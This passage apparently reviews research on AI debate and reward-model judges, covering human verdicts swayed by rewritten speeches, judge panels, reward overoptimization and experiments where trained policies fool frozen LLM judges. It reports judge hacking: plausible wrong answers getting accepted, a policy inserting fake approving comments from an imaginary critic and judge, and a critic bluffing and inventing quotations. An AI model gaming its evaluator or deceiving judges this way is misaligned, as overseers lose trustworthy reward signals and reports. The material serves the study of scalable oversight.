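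People chose the rewritten side in 174 of 297 verdicts, or 59%. To remove the advantage of speaking first, the researchers compared the first speaker's win rate when its own speeches had been rewritten (66.9%) with its win rate when its opponent's had (49.7%). They estimate that the rewriting shifted the verdicts by half of that gap, or 8.6 percentage points (p = 0.002).

The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant by itself. Oddly, the first speaker won 70.8% of the ordinary debates, slightly more than it won with rewritten speeches. The rewriting seems to have helped the second speaker a lot and the first speaker not at all, though only 72 people judged the ordinary debates.

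The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of these styles in an average debate, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of the six models towards the rewritten side and moved none away. The models followed that side in 75% of their verdicts, but the selection guaranteed a high figure. The human result is more informative, because arguments selected for swaying models also swayed people. But these debaters were following instructions to use a certain style, and debaters trained on thousands of verdicts could discover much more effective styles.

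*The Diamond Necklace* illustrates how people went wrong. The thief is a guest whose pointed heels left marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 people who cited physical evidence such as the heel marks to explain their verdict, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many of those 16 thought the pockets had given the colonel a better chance to hide the necklace. One person, who judged a debate in which the colonel's accuser had the longer, rewritten speeches, found that side more persuasive because it drew attention to the pockets.

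Liu and colleagues suggest that checklists might help judges focus on the right evidence. A checklist could have helped here, but its writer would need to know which evidence mattered, and that might differ from case to case. In the quarterback story, for example, people who relied on physical evidence were right less often than the rest (63% against 76%).

In the study, accuracy also varied widely with speaking order. People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The models had almost exactly the reverse pattern, at 43% and 63%. But the order was fixed for each story, so the human figures compare two stories with two others, and one pair may have been harder for people.

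### More verdicts from the same people

A reward predictor that imitated these judges perfectly would also favour the rewritten side. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the wordier debater in a debate where the other debater is right. The predictor's training loss is lowest when it gives the wordier debater a 60% chance of winning. With 100 human verdicts on that debate, we would know the true percentage to within about ten points, and with 10,000 to within about one point. The extra verdicts would make the estimate of people's choices more precise, but the predictor would still favour the wrong debater.

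Under the scoring described earlier, a debater's reward is its predicted chance of winning minus 0.5, so a wordier debater with a predicted 60% chance receives +0.1. This advantage is small in a single debate, but when it recurs over a million debates, the learning algorithm will train the debaters to use more words.

Careless mistakes by human judges do less harm than systematic errors, because they take votes from both the right and the wrong side. When many people err in the same direction on the same kind of debate, the predictor cannot distinguish the error from any other human preference.

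Instead of collecting more verdicts, one could try to get better ones by keeping only those that people are confident in. This worked in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, where people were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. It would not have worked on the detective debates, where the most confident people were right less than half the time and higher confidence went with slightly more votes for the rewritten side. Filtering by confidence probably helps when people can tell how little they know, but not when an argument has convinced them of something false.

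Hiring experienced judges might not help, since people who had judged debates before or knew a lot about detective stories were no more accurate than the others. Recognising the bias helped people resist it. The 88 people who could say afterwards which side's speeches were biased had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were no better at finding the culprit, perhaps because distrusting the biased side is a mistake whenever that side is right.

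### Panels of varied judges

A debater can exploit one person's predictable mistakes, so several researchers have proposed using a panel of different judges. According to Carro and colleagues, Irving, who led the 2018 debate proposal, suggested this in a 2025 list of cognitive science research areas for the UK AI Security Institute. A panel is meant to make verdicts harder to exploit without changing the rules of the debate, unlike the institute's proposal to let Bob overwrite some of the judge's answers.

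According to Carro and colleagues' summary, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, and that a varied jury may reduce the risk. To see why variety matters, suppose five judges are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 0.9% of questions. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong on 10%, and adding more judges who make those errors does not lower that rate.

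When most people are wrong about a question, a vote makes matters worse. For a panel of three people drawn at random, the human accuracies on the detective stories would give these results:

- On the quarterback story, where 72% of people were right, the majority would be right 81% of the time.
- On the briefcase story, where 29% were right, it would be right only 20% of the time.

Carro and colleagues tested voting by putting people into groups of three after the experiment. The members of each group had read the same debate and voted separately. With votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With simple majority votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5% (p = 0.028 for both).

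Those gains are the change in a panel's accuracy from before a debate to after it, so most of the improvement comes from the debate. To see what voting adds, we have to compare panels with individuals who read the same kind of debate. In the three experiments that supplied the panels' members, individuals were right 54% to 63% of the time after the debate. Voting may therefore have added a few points, but with only 72 panels, a difference that small is uncertain.

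Voting was also less reliable in groups where most members shared a false belief about the general topic. After the debate, the weighted vote in these groups was right 44% of the time, compared with 86% in groups where most members held the true belief. The 44% was a large improvement on 19% before the debate, but still below the 50% expected from guessing.

When people could discuss the debate before deciding, their accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%, but their confidence rose by five points.

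Voting helped language models even less. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, two assigned one belief and the third assigned the other, went from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it with simple majority votes, and from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted votes. Neither gain was significant, and panels of seven did not do significantly better. This is roughly what the theory predicts for copies of one model, which presumably share most of their weaknesses.

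Forcing the three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. During discussion, judges who disagreed with the majority often gave in, and they did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from several models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, although part of that gain only recovered accuracy lost during the debate. The judges on these panels also had different invented backgrounds, so we can't tell whether the mixture of models explains the better result. Carro and colleagues did not test voting among varied models, the arrangement the theory recommends most directly.

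Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found in *SLMJURY* that voting helped very little, even among different small models. A majority vote of three improved accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, and discussion lowered it in every arrangement they tried. Their judges were given the correct answer and only had to compare a student's solution with it, so a panel may have had few errors to correct. Still, the result is another reason not to assume that several models judge better than one.

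A panel of people with different backgrounds could also supply the verdicts that train a reward predictor, but this would multiply the cost of each label. Developers might spend the money better on judges who are likely to disagree than on a larger number of similar ones.

The voting experiments used debates about statements the researchers wrote in advance, but a debater in training would have more freedom to choose its claims. If the five imaginary judges each make unrelated mistakes on 10% of questions, a debater choosing among 10,000 claims would still find about 86 on which the majority is wrong. Voudouris and colleagues therefore argue that a jury has to be reliable even on the worst claims a debater can reach.

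## What happens when one model is trained to satisfy a fixed judge

A judge that makes few mistakes on a policy's early answers can make many on its later ones. Suppose a policy faces problems it can't solve, and a frozen judge accepts 5% of its wrong answers. Only that 5% earns a reward, so training makes answers of that kind more common. If each round of training doubles the odds of an accepted answer against a rejected one, the accepted share grows from 5% to 93% in eight rounds. The judge would still reject 95% of the original answers.

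Most measurements of this effect come from a single model that answers questions and has no opponent.

### True reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be trained against a reward predictor before its answers get worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller predictors, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a policy's answers against each predictor. Because the large model could score any answer, they could track the "true" reward throughout the optimisation.

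The predictor's score kept climbing, while the true reward climbed, peaked and fell. Under reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the formula

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

- R is the true reward, counted from 0 for the untrained policy.
- d is how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become.
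- α is the gain in true reward per unit of distance when d is 1.
- β controls how quickly that gain shrinks. Each time d grows by a factor of 2.72, the average gain per unit of distance falls by β.

The true reward peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, it reaches a maximum of 1.36 at d = 2.7 and falls back to zero at d = 7.4. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises it to 1.79.

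Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to different kinds of error. Random errors in the predictor's scores lower α, because some of the model's training favors answers that the predictor merely overrates. They think β mostly reflects distribution shift. For example, if longer answers were always better in the predictor's training data, the predictor will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

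Larger predictors had about the same α but a smaller β, so a policy could train against them for longer before its answers got worse. Predictors of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and beyond that larger ones generally improved faster. This is evidence against the 2018 inference that a less capable predictor needs fewer verdicts, although Gao and colleagues mention that other internal OpenAI findings contradicted the threshold result.

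Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point worked like stopping the training early. It limited the damage, but at any given distance from that point, the policy earned no more true reward than it did without the penalty.

These experiments treat the large reward model's scores as the truth, so they measure only what happens when a predictor's scores differ from its judge's. A human judge's own mistakes would make the problem worse. Gao and colleagues also warn that the trend might not hold for policies capable enough to manipulate the predictor deliberately.

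### What later work kept and what it changed

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this rise and fall as consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods like DPO, which train no separate reward predictor, when GPT-4's verdicts serve as the true reward. But a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall seems better established than the exact formula.

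Relabelling during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, should delay the fall. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into *k* rounds, with a new predictor for each, adds βd log *k* to the final reward. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from ten to twenty.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the result depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

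√min(log M, K)

With few comparisons, log M is the smaller term, and moving the policy further from its starting point does not increase the true reward. In this theory, increasing the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 500,000 raises the largest gain by only about 24%. The safe KL divergence grows in proportion to log M, so each doubling of the labels adds the same small amount to it.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The rule fitted well, though log M without the square root fitted about as well for their smallest predictor. They selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy. If the rule carries over to debate, collecting many more human verdicts will be a slow way to make a predictor safer to train against.

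### School mathematics against frozen judges

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training helped at first. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found almost no such initial benefit with prompted LLM judges. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. Before training, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems, respectively.

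The judges were general-purpose models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wang showed each judge a problem and a solution but not the correct answer, asked whether the final answer was right, and based the reward on how strongly the judge preferred "Yes" to "No". The policy wrote eight solutions to each problem, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight. Wang counted an answer as accepted if it scored above a threshold, set at the start so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers.

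To measure how badly the judge came to be wrong, Wang defines the fooled fraction:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FPR₀ is that share before training. If the judge accepts no more wrong answers than it did at the start, h is 0. If it accepts all of them, h is 1. When the smaller policy trained against a judge with 3 billion parameters, the share rose from 26.5% to 86%, so

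h = (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265) = 0.595 / 0.735 ≈ 0.81

On the test problems, this judge accepted 57% of the policy's answers before training and 91% after 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. At least 66% of the answers were therefore wrong but accepted after 150 steps, compared with at least 24% before training.

A judge with 7 billion parameters degraded much less. Its acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose only from 47% to 58%, and the policy's accuracy stayed at 33%. But the share of wrong answers it accepted in training rose from 16% to 47%. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose more than four percentage points above its starting level.

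Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward to check whether these policies could have learned much in so short a run. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges had limited its improvement. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could easily be chance, so we can't attribute its failure to improve to the judges. With the answer key, though, its accuracy on the original test didn't fall much (it was 32% after 150 steps), which suggests that the 3B judge did cause the drop to 25%.

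A developer who watched accuracy during training might have missed all this, because the policies' sampled answers became more accurate early on in 11 of the 12 combinations. Wang examined four of these and found that the policy was mostly giving its most likely answer more consistently. With the 3B judge, the smaller policy's accuracy rose by 13 points when it sampled answers at random, but by only 0.4 points when it always gave its most likely answer.

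The wrong answers the judges accepted mostly looked like ordinary schoolwork. In one, every step is right except the last sum, which is given as 31 instead of 41. In a sample of 220, the first error was usually a wrong plan for solving the problem, and arithmetic slips were the second most common. The accepted wrong answers were no longer than the rejected ones, so a filter for odd-looking text would probably have caught very few.

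### The gap between policy and judge, or the judge itself

The 7B judge may have done better than the 3B judge because it was further ahead of the policy, or because it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wang calls these the gap account and the judge account. Kenton and colleagues support the gap account, writing of their 2026 training experiment that judge hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy".

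The two accounts have different consequences for the 2018 plan. If the gap between the debaters and the judge is what matters, debaters that keep improving will eventually become too strong for any fixed judge. A small but accurate judge might remain usable however strong the debaters become if its own accuracy matters instead.

Weakening the judge alone can't distinguish between them, because it lowers the judge's accuracy and changes the gap at the same time. Wang therefore varied the policy too. The table shows eight of his combinations of judge and policy. AUC, measured before training, is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

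| Judge | Policy | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Final fooled fraction | Steps until h reached 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 45%, 99% | 0.98 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 27%, 86% | 0.82 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 36%, 78% | 0.65 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 16%, 47% | 0.37 | 192 (estimated) |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 22%, 54% | 0.41 | 90 |
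| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 28%, 76% | 0.67 | 44 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 27%, 89% | 0.85 | 25 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 55%, 99% | 0.98 | 30 |

The 3B judge has 6.3 times as many parameters as the 0.5B policy, while the 7B judge has only 4.9 times as many as the 1.5B policy. If the gap account were right, the 3B judge should take at least as long to be fooled. But the fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps with the 3B judge and about 90 with the 7B judge. A second comparison that Wang had chosen in advance, between the 1.5B judge with the smaller policy and the 3B judge with the larger one, was also inconsistent with the gap account.

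Over all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC tended to end with a lower fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The gap's correlation with the fooled fraction was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. But the difference between these two correlations could be zero, so 12 combinations are too few to show that AUC is the better predictor. Neither AUC nor the gap was clearly correlated with the speed of judge hacking.

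AUC also leaves a lot unexplained. The Llama and OLMo judges began with nearly the same AUC, yet training against the OLMo judge fooled it much more deeply. Similarly, in the story-writing experiments in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a judge that was 79.2% accurate on a fixed test produced a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

The two accounts may be hard to separate, because a judge's accuracy depends on whose answers it is judging. Four of Wang's judges judged answers from both policies, and all four had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. Better policies presumably make mistakes that are harder to spot. A fixed judge could therefore become less accurate as the policies improve.

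Evidence on whether stronger policies exploit a fixed judge faster is mixed:

- Gao and colleagues tried policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both.
- With Wang's 7B judge, the larger policy pushed the fooled fraction to one half in about half as many steps. It had no such lead in reaching 0.3, and against the 3B judge it was slower.
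- In the story-writing experiments, policies trained by a judge that reasons before answering peaked at around step 130 with 8 billion parameters and step 320 with 4 billion, while smaller ones were still near their best at step 460. With a judge that answers directly, larger policies simply did better.

The story-writing experiments also found that enlarging the judge still helped when it was already larger than the policy. Policies with 4 billion parameters were rated 1467, 1513 and 1630 when trained with direct-answer judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. Another learned judge gave these ratings, and a small check with a different model was inconclusive.

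The most important case for debate is a judge clearly weaker than the policy, and Wang barely tested it. His only judge smaller than its policy was the 0.6B Qwen3 model, which solved 58.5% of the test problems, compared with 61% for the policy. After training, the policy fooled this judge almost completely, but the same happened with the 1.5B judge he used for comparison, so the experiment could hardly show whether a wider gap in ability makes a judge easier to fool.

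Wang's experiments show that a judge can be several times larger than the policy and come to accept most of its wrong answers. They also count against the idea that the size gap alone determines how quickly this happens. They can't show how a small judge would fare against a much stronger policy, or against one that trains on harder material. Each combination had only two to four runs, and the judges gave one-word answers without reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, carried out the computations and wrote the manuscript. Wang says he checked all the figures.

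All of Wang's judges were also untrained, unlike a reward predictor. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) suggests that training can help. When a policy was trained against an ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, that judge's scores rose quickly, but scores from a much larger judge showed only limited improvement. Policies trained against a small judge that had been fine-tuned to match the larger one did earn high ratings from the larger judge. However, some policies in the paper earned high ratings by writing text that misled LLM judges, so even a high rating from a larger judge doesn't prove that the work is good.

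### Making the judge answer first

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) also used GSM8K, but had each policy judge its own answers without the answer key. The policy wrote four answers to each problem, and DPO made the accepted ones more likely than the rejected ones. Zhou used the key only to measure accuracy, not to train the policy. Zhou also had the policy answer with little reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers to exploit.

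Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to satisfy the judge raised the share of its answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94% on 1,319 test problems, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the same training method rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate barely changed and accuracy rose by three points, so the judge's reward caused the inflated acceptance rate.

The difference between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, because acceptance can't exceed 100%. A model that is usually right therefore has less room to exploit the judge. When the same model reasoned at length and solved 84% of a related set of problems, the difference was only nine percentage points. Debate is meant for questions near the limit of the debaters' ability, where they will often be wrong.

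Llama, Gemma and larger Qwen models also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training, although the policy had never trained against them. A panel that accepted an answer only if judges from three model families all agreed still passed 55% of the wrong ones. Training against the panel's verdicts raised the share of the policy's wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. For a fourth judge, which had no part in that training, the share rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou's explanation is that all of these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so a more plausible mistake fools them all.

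Judge hacking didn't appear every time. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. One training run without judge hacking therefore doesn't prove that a judge is safe.

Telling the judge to work out the problem for itself and reject anything doubtful didn't help much, and it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then had the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. In a test on 128 problems, the judge accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could still see the policy's answer.

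A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate on those problems, which is 7% for a judge that solves 93% of them. A rate of 71.9% means that the policy's answer was influencing what the judge claimed to have worked out.

Zhou also trained the policy with a stricter version of the reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented judge hacking, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

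### Can a weaker judge do the same?

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, while the policy it judged solved about 20%. In scalable oversight, the judge would usually be weaker than the policy.

Zhou tested weaker judges on programming problems. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge picked one. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the judge accepted the chosen programs than those programs passed their tests.

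| Judge | Judging the program directly | Writing its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 |
| 8B | 37.8 | 22.7 |

The remedy helped the 8B judge but made the 1.7B judge slightly worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. Zhou concludes that the judge has to be able to solve the task.

If a weak judge applies the remedy strictly and accepts only answers that match its own, it also rejects every correct answer that it couldn't find itself. In the debates run by Elasky and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash judged puzzle solutions well but could rarely solve the puzzles itself. Under a matching rule, it would reject most correct solutions, and the policy would get no reward for solving a puzzle that the judge could not.

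A weak judge might still commit to an answer on a smaller question. In the debate about primes, for example, it could decide whether 9 is prime before reading either debater's claims about it. Zhou's experiments did not include debates, so this remains untested. It would also work only if the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a question that the judge can answer alone.

Even this remedy would be difficult to apply to a reward predictor trained on human verdicts, because the predictor learns to turn a transcript into a score and never works out an answer that it could commit to. Zhou's method also requires a single correct answer to match, and predicting who won a debate doesn't have one. An LLM judge could use the remedy on some questions, but to get the same protection from a reward predictor, a developer would have to change what it learns to produce.

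## Training two debaters against a weaker fixed judge

In a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent can prevent judge hacking over a long training run. They trained one copy of a policy against a frozen judge with no opponent, and another with a critic that learned alongside it. The judge had no training on human verdicts, so the experiment tests debate with a weaker judge but not the reward predictor that Irving and colleagues had in mind.

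### One model in both roles

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The tasks were mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The policy trained on half of the problems, and its performance was measured on the other half, the validation set. Only one comparison run used the answer key for training.

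The judge alone solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below this and soon passed it, so the judge was weaker for most of the training. The gap was not wide, since even a policy trained on the answer key peaked at about 77%.

The researchers compared three protocols, which they name after the order in which the players write.

- A: Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. This is ordinary RLAIF.
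- AB: Bob reads Alice's solution and writes a critique before the judge decides.
- ABA: Alice also writes a rebuttal to Bob's critique.

The comparison run used reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checked Alice's final answer against the key and gave her 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't. This run shows roughly how well the policy could do with a judge that never made a mistake.

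Each player's reward was their share of the judge's eight votes, *r* for Alice and 1 − *r* for Bob. Both players reasoned before writing, and neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning.

A single model played both roles with different prompts. For each debate, the training method picked one turn at random, generated the earlier turns once, sampled several alternatives for the chosen turn, and continued the debate from each alternative to the end. If it picked Bob's turn, for instance, it sampled several critiques of the same solution and used the verdicts to compare them. In AB, each role received about half of the training.

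After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer from the debate. In their post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues his side whether or not it is right. Bob may even lie, because the developers care only about whether Alice's solutions are correct.

### A score for the judge

To track judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines the number of correct answers that the judge accepts (TP) or rejects (FN) with the number of wrong answers that it accepts (FP) or rejects (TN):

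MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It is 1 if every verdict is right, around 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The table shows it for 100 hypothetical answers, 70 of them correct.

| | Early in training | After Alice learns to fool the judge | After Bob learns to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (TP) | 63 | 69 | 35 |
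| Correct answers rejected (FN) | 7 | 1 | 35 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 9 | 24 | 1 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 21 | 6 | 29 |
| Verdicts that are right | 84% | 75% | 64% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

In the first column, the MCC is (63 × 21 − 9 × 7) / √(72 × 70 × 30 × 28), or 1,260 / 2,058. When Alice learns to fool the judge, the MCC falls by almost half, but the share of right verdicts drops by only nine points because most of the answers are correct and the judge accepts nearly all of them. The MCC also falls when Bob persuades the judge to reject correct answers, so it can detect hacking by either player. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

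### Keeping the peak

Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily fell. Her accuracy on the validation problems rose and then declined, much as Gao and colleagues had found with reward models. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
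| Judge without a critic (A) | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic (AB) | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Replacing the judge with the answer key would have raised the peak by 4.67 percentage points, and adding a critic raised it by 2.11. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap. This percentage is less certain than it looks. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures were exact, the share would be 23%. The answer-key figure also comes from a single run, while the others pool three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although they tend to succeed or fail together.

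The two-point difference matters less than how accuracy changed after the peak. A developer can find the peak only with an answer key, and a developer who had one would train on it directly. Without a key, the developer sees Alice's reward keep rising even after her accuracy starts to fall. A policy trained without a critic might therefore finish well below 72.6%. Training past the peak lowers accuracy much less when there is a critic.

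Some of this stability may come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debate runs to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A policy that changes more slowly takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses, so comparing the runs at the same step probably makes debate look better than it is.

The researchers tested whether the players had stopped learning by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Alice's win rate against the current Bob couldn't show this, since it would stay flat if both players improved at the same speed. Bob improved for roughly the first 25% of the training steps and Alice for the first 40%, and neither improved consistently after that. This makes an imminent collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

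Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways of helping the judge without a critic, and both did worse than the baseline. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster judge hacking. Making Alice write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper. Every policy they trained alone against the judge learned to hack it. They suspect that strong training against any fixed source of reward would lead to hacking, however intelligent the judge, unless something in the training counteracts it. If they are right, the dispute over whether judge hacking depends on the judge's accuracy or on its distance from the policy is only about how soon hacking happens.

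### How the solutions and critiques changed

One of the baseline problems is about a secretary's in-box. During the day, the boss puts nine letters on the pile, numbered in order of arrival, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, we learn only that letter 8 has been typed. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters?

Alice assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and that the secretary would type it first, so she counted only the possible sets of remaining letters among the first seven and answered 2⁷, or 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the others are finished. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 could take any of *k* + 1 places in the order or be done already, and adding these cases over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704.

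Although this run had no Bob, Alice's written solution went on to include approving comments from an imaginary Bob and an imaginary judge, such as "Bob can't find flaws". The real judge repeated her argument and accepted the answer.

About 90% of Alice's solutions contained impersonations of this kind 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Alice also adopted an authoritative tone, took shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, even though it was prompted to ignore persuasive language. In Wang's experiments, by contrast, the wrong answers that fooled the judge looked like ordinary schoolwork. A filter could catch fake judge comments, but the policy would probably then find a less obvious way to fool the judge.

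With a real Bob to answer her, Alice did not develop the same habits, though she still took shortcuts. Bob often found real mistakes. In one debate, Alice had to minimise an expression. She showed that a quantity could not fall below about 3.62 and assumed that it could reach that value. Bob replied, within his 100-word limit, that at that value a key equation has only one real solution, but the problem needs three. The judge checked this and rejected her answer.

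In another debate, Alice correctly found the values of *x* that make three expressions a geometric sequence, and Bob bluffed by claiming that she had contradicted herself. The judge calculated the terms for *x* = 64, which are 6, 4 and 8/3, saw that each is two-thirds of the one before, and accepted her solution.

Bob's prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But his reward was 0 if he confirmed a solution and all eight votes went to Alice, and by late in training he rarely conceded anything. A second prompt, which told him to argue against every solution, led to the same behaviour. When he had no good objection, he criticised skipped steps or questioned the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers.

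In the 2018 version of the game, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to argue against the truth. In AB, Bob can't gain by agreeing with Alice, so he has to mislead the judge whenever she is right. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in early experiments, but the results were no better than those without a critic.

### Why the critiques had to be short

In preliminary runs, Bob's critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to side with the longer argument. When the judge rejects all of Alice's attempts at a problem, her correct solutions earn no more reward than her wrong ones, so she can't learn from that problem.

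The researchers therefore limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, with a penalty that grew with each extra word, but let his private reasoning be any length. The three limits gave similar peak accuracy. At 150 words Bob used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, but Alice's accuracy held up.

Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models unless the rules restrain the players. Part of the reason is that Alice goes first and has to write a solution that will survive any objection, while Bob can read it before picking the objection most likely to work. They see some good in this, since it forces Alice to write overwhelmingly convincing solutions. But the transcripts also show Bob using capital letters and insisting that her solution contains a catastrophic flaw,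 which is hard to see as useful scrutiny.

The hundred-word limit may not leave Bob enough room to explain a subtle error that runs through several steps, though it was enough to explain that an equation has too few solutions. If Bob can't explain the error, the judge may accept the solution and reward Alice for it.

Choosing the word limit could also be hard on a task without an answer key. A developer would notice Bob winning nearly every debate, but couldn't tell whether he was misleading the judge or Alice was usually wrong. A word limit also addresses only one of the judge's weaknesses. The detective debates suggest that people may share that weakness, so a reward predictor trained on human verdicts might need a similar limit.

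### A weaker judge and the value of a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The judge could hardly have solved the problems in so few words, so it had to rely on what the players wrote.

Alice hacked this judge very quickly when she had no opponent. Adding a critic kept the judge's MCC more stable and improved Alice's accuracy, and following the critic with a rebuttal improved both further. With the rebuttal, her validation accuracy nearly matched her accuracy under the ordinary judge with a critic alone. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the ordinary judge's but declined at a similar rate, and the researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. In early tests with the ordinary judge, a rebuttal made no difference, apparently because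 that judge was already resisting hacking well.

Earlier experiments by Arnesen and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues had found that replies helped little. Alice's rebuttal may have mattered here because so many of Bob's accusations were false. Against the weakened judge, he made up quotations from Alice's solution and claimed that she had misread the problem. The judge couldn't easily check these claims, so it accepted them too often until Alice could reply.

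Her rebuttals were also flawed. She used bold type and capitals and accused Bob in turn. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without a rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues take this as tentative evidence for longer debates, but admit that the players did not behave as hoped.
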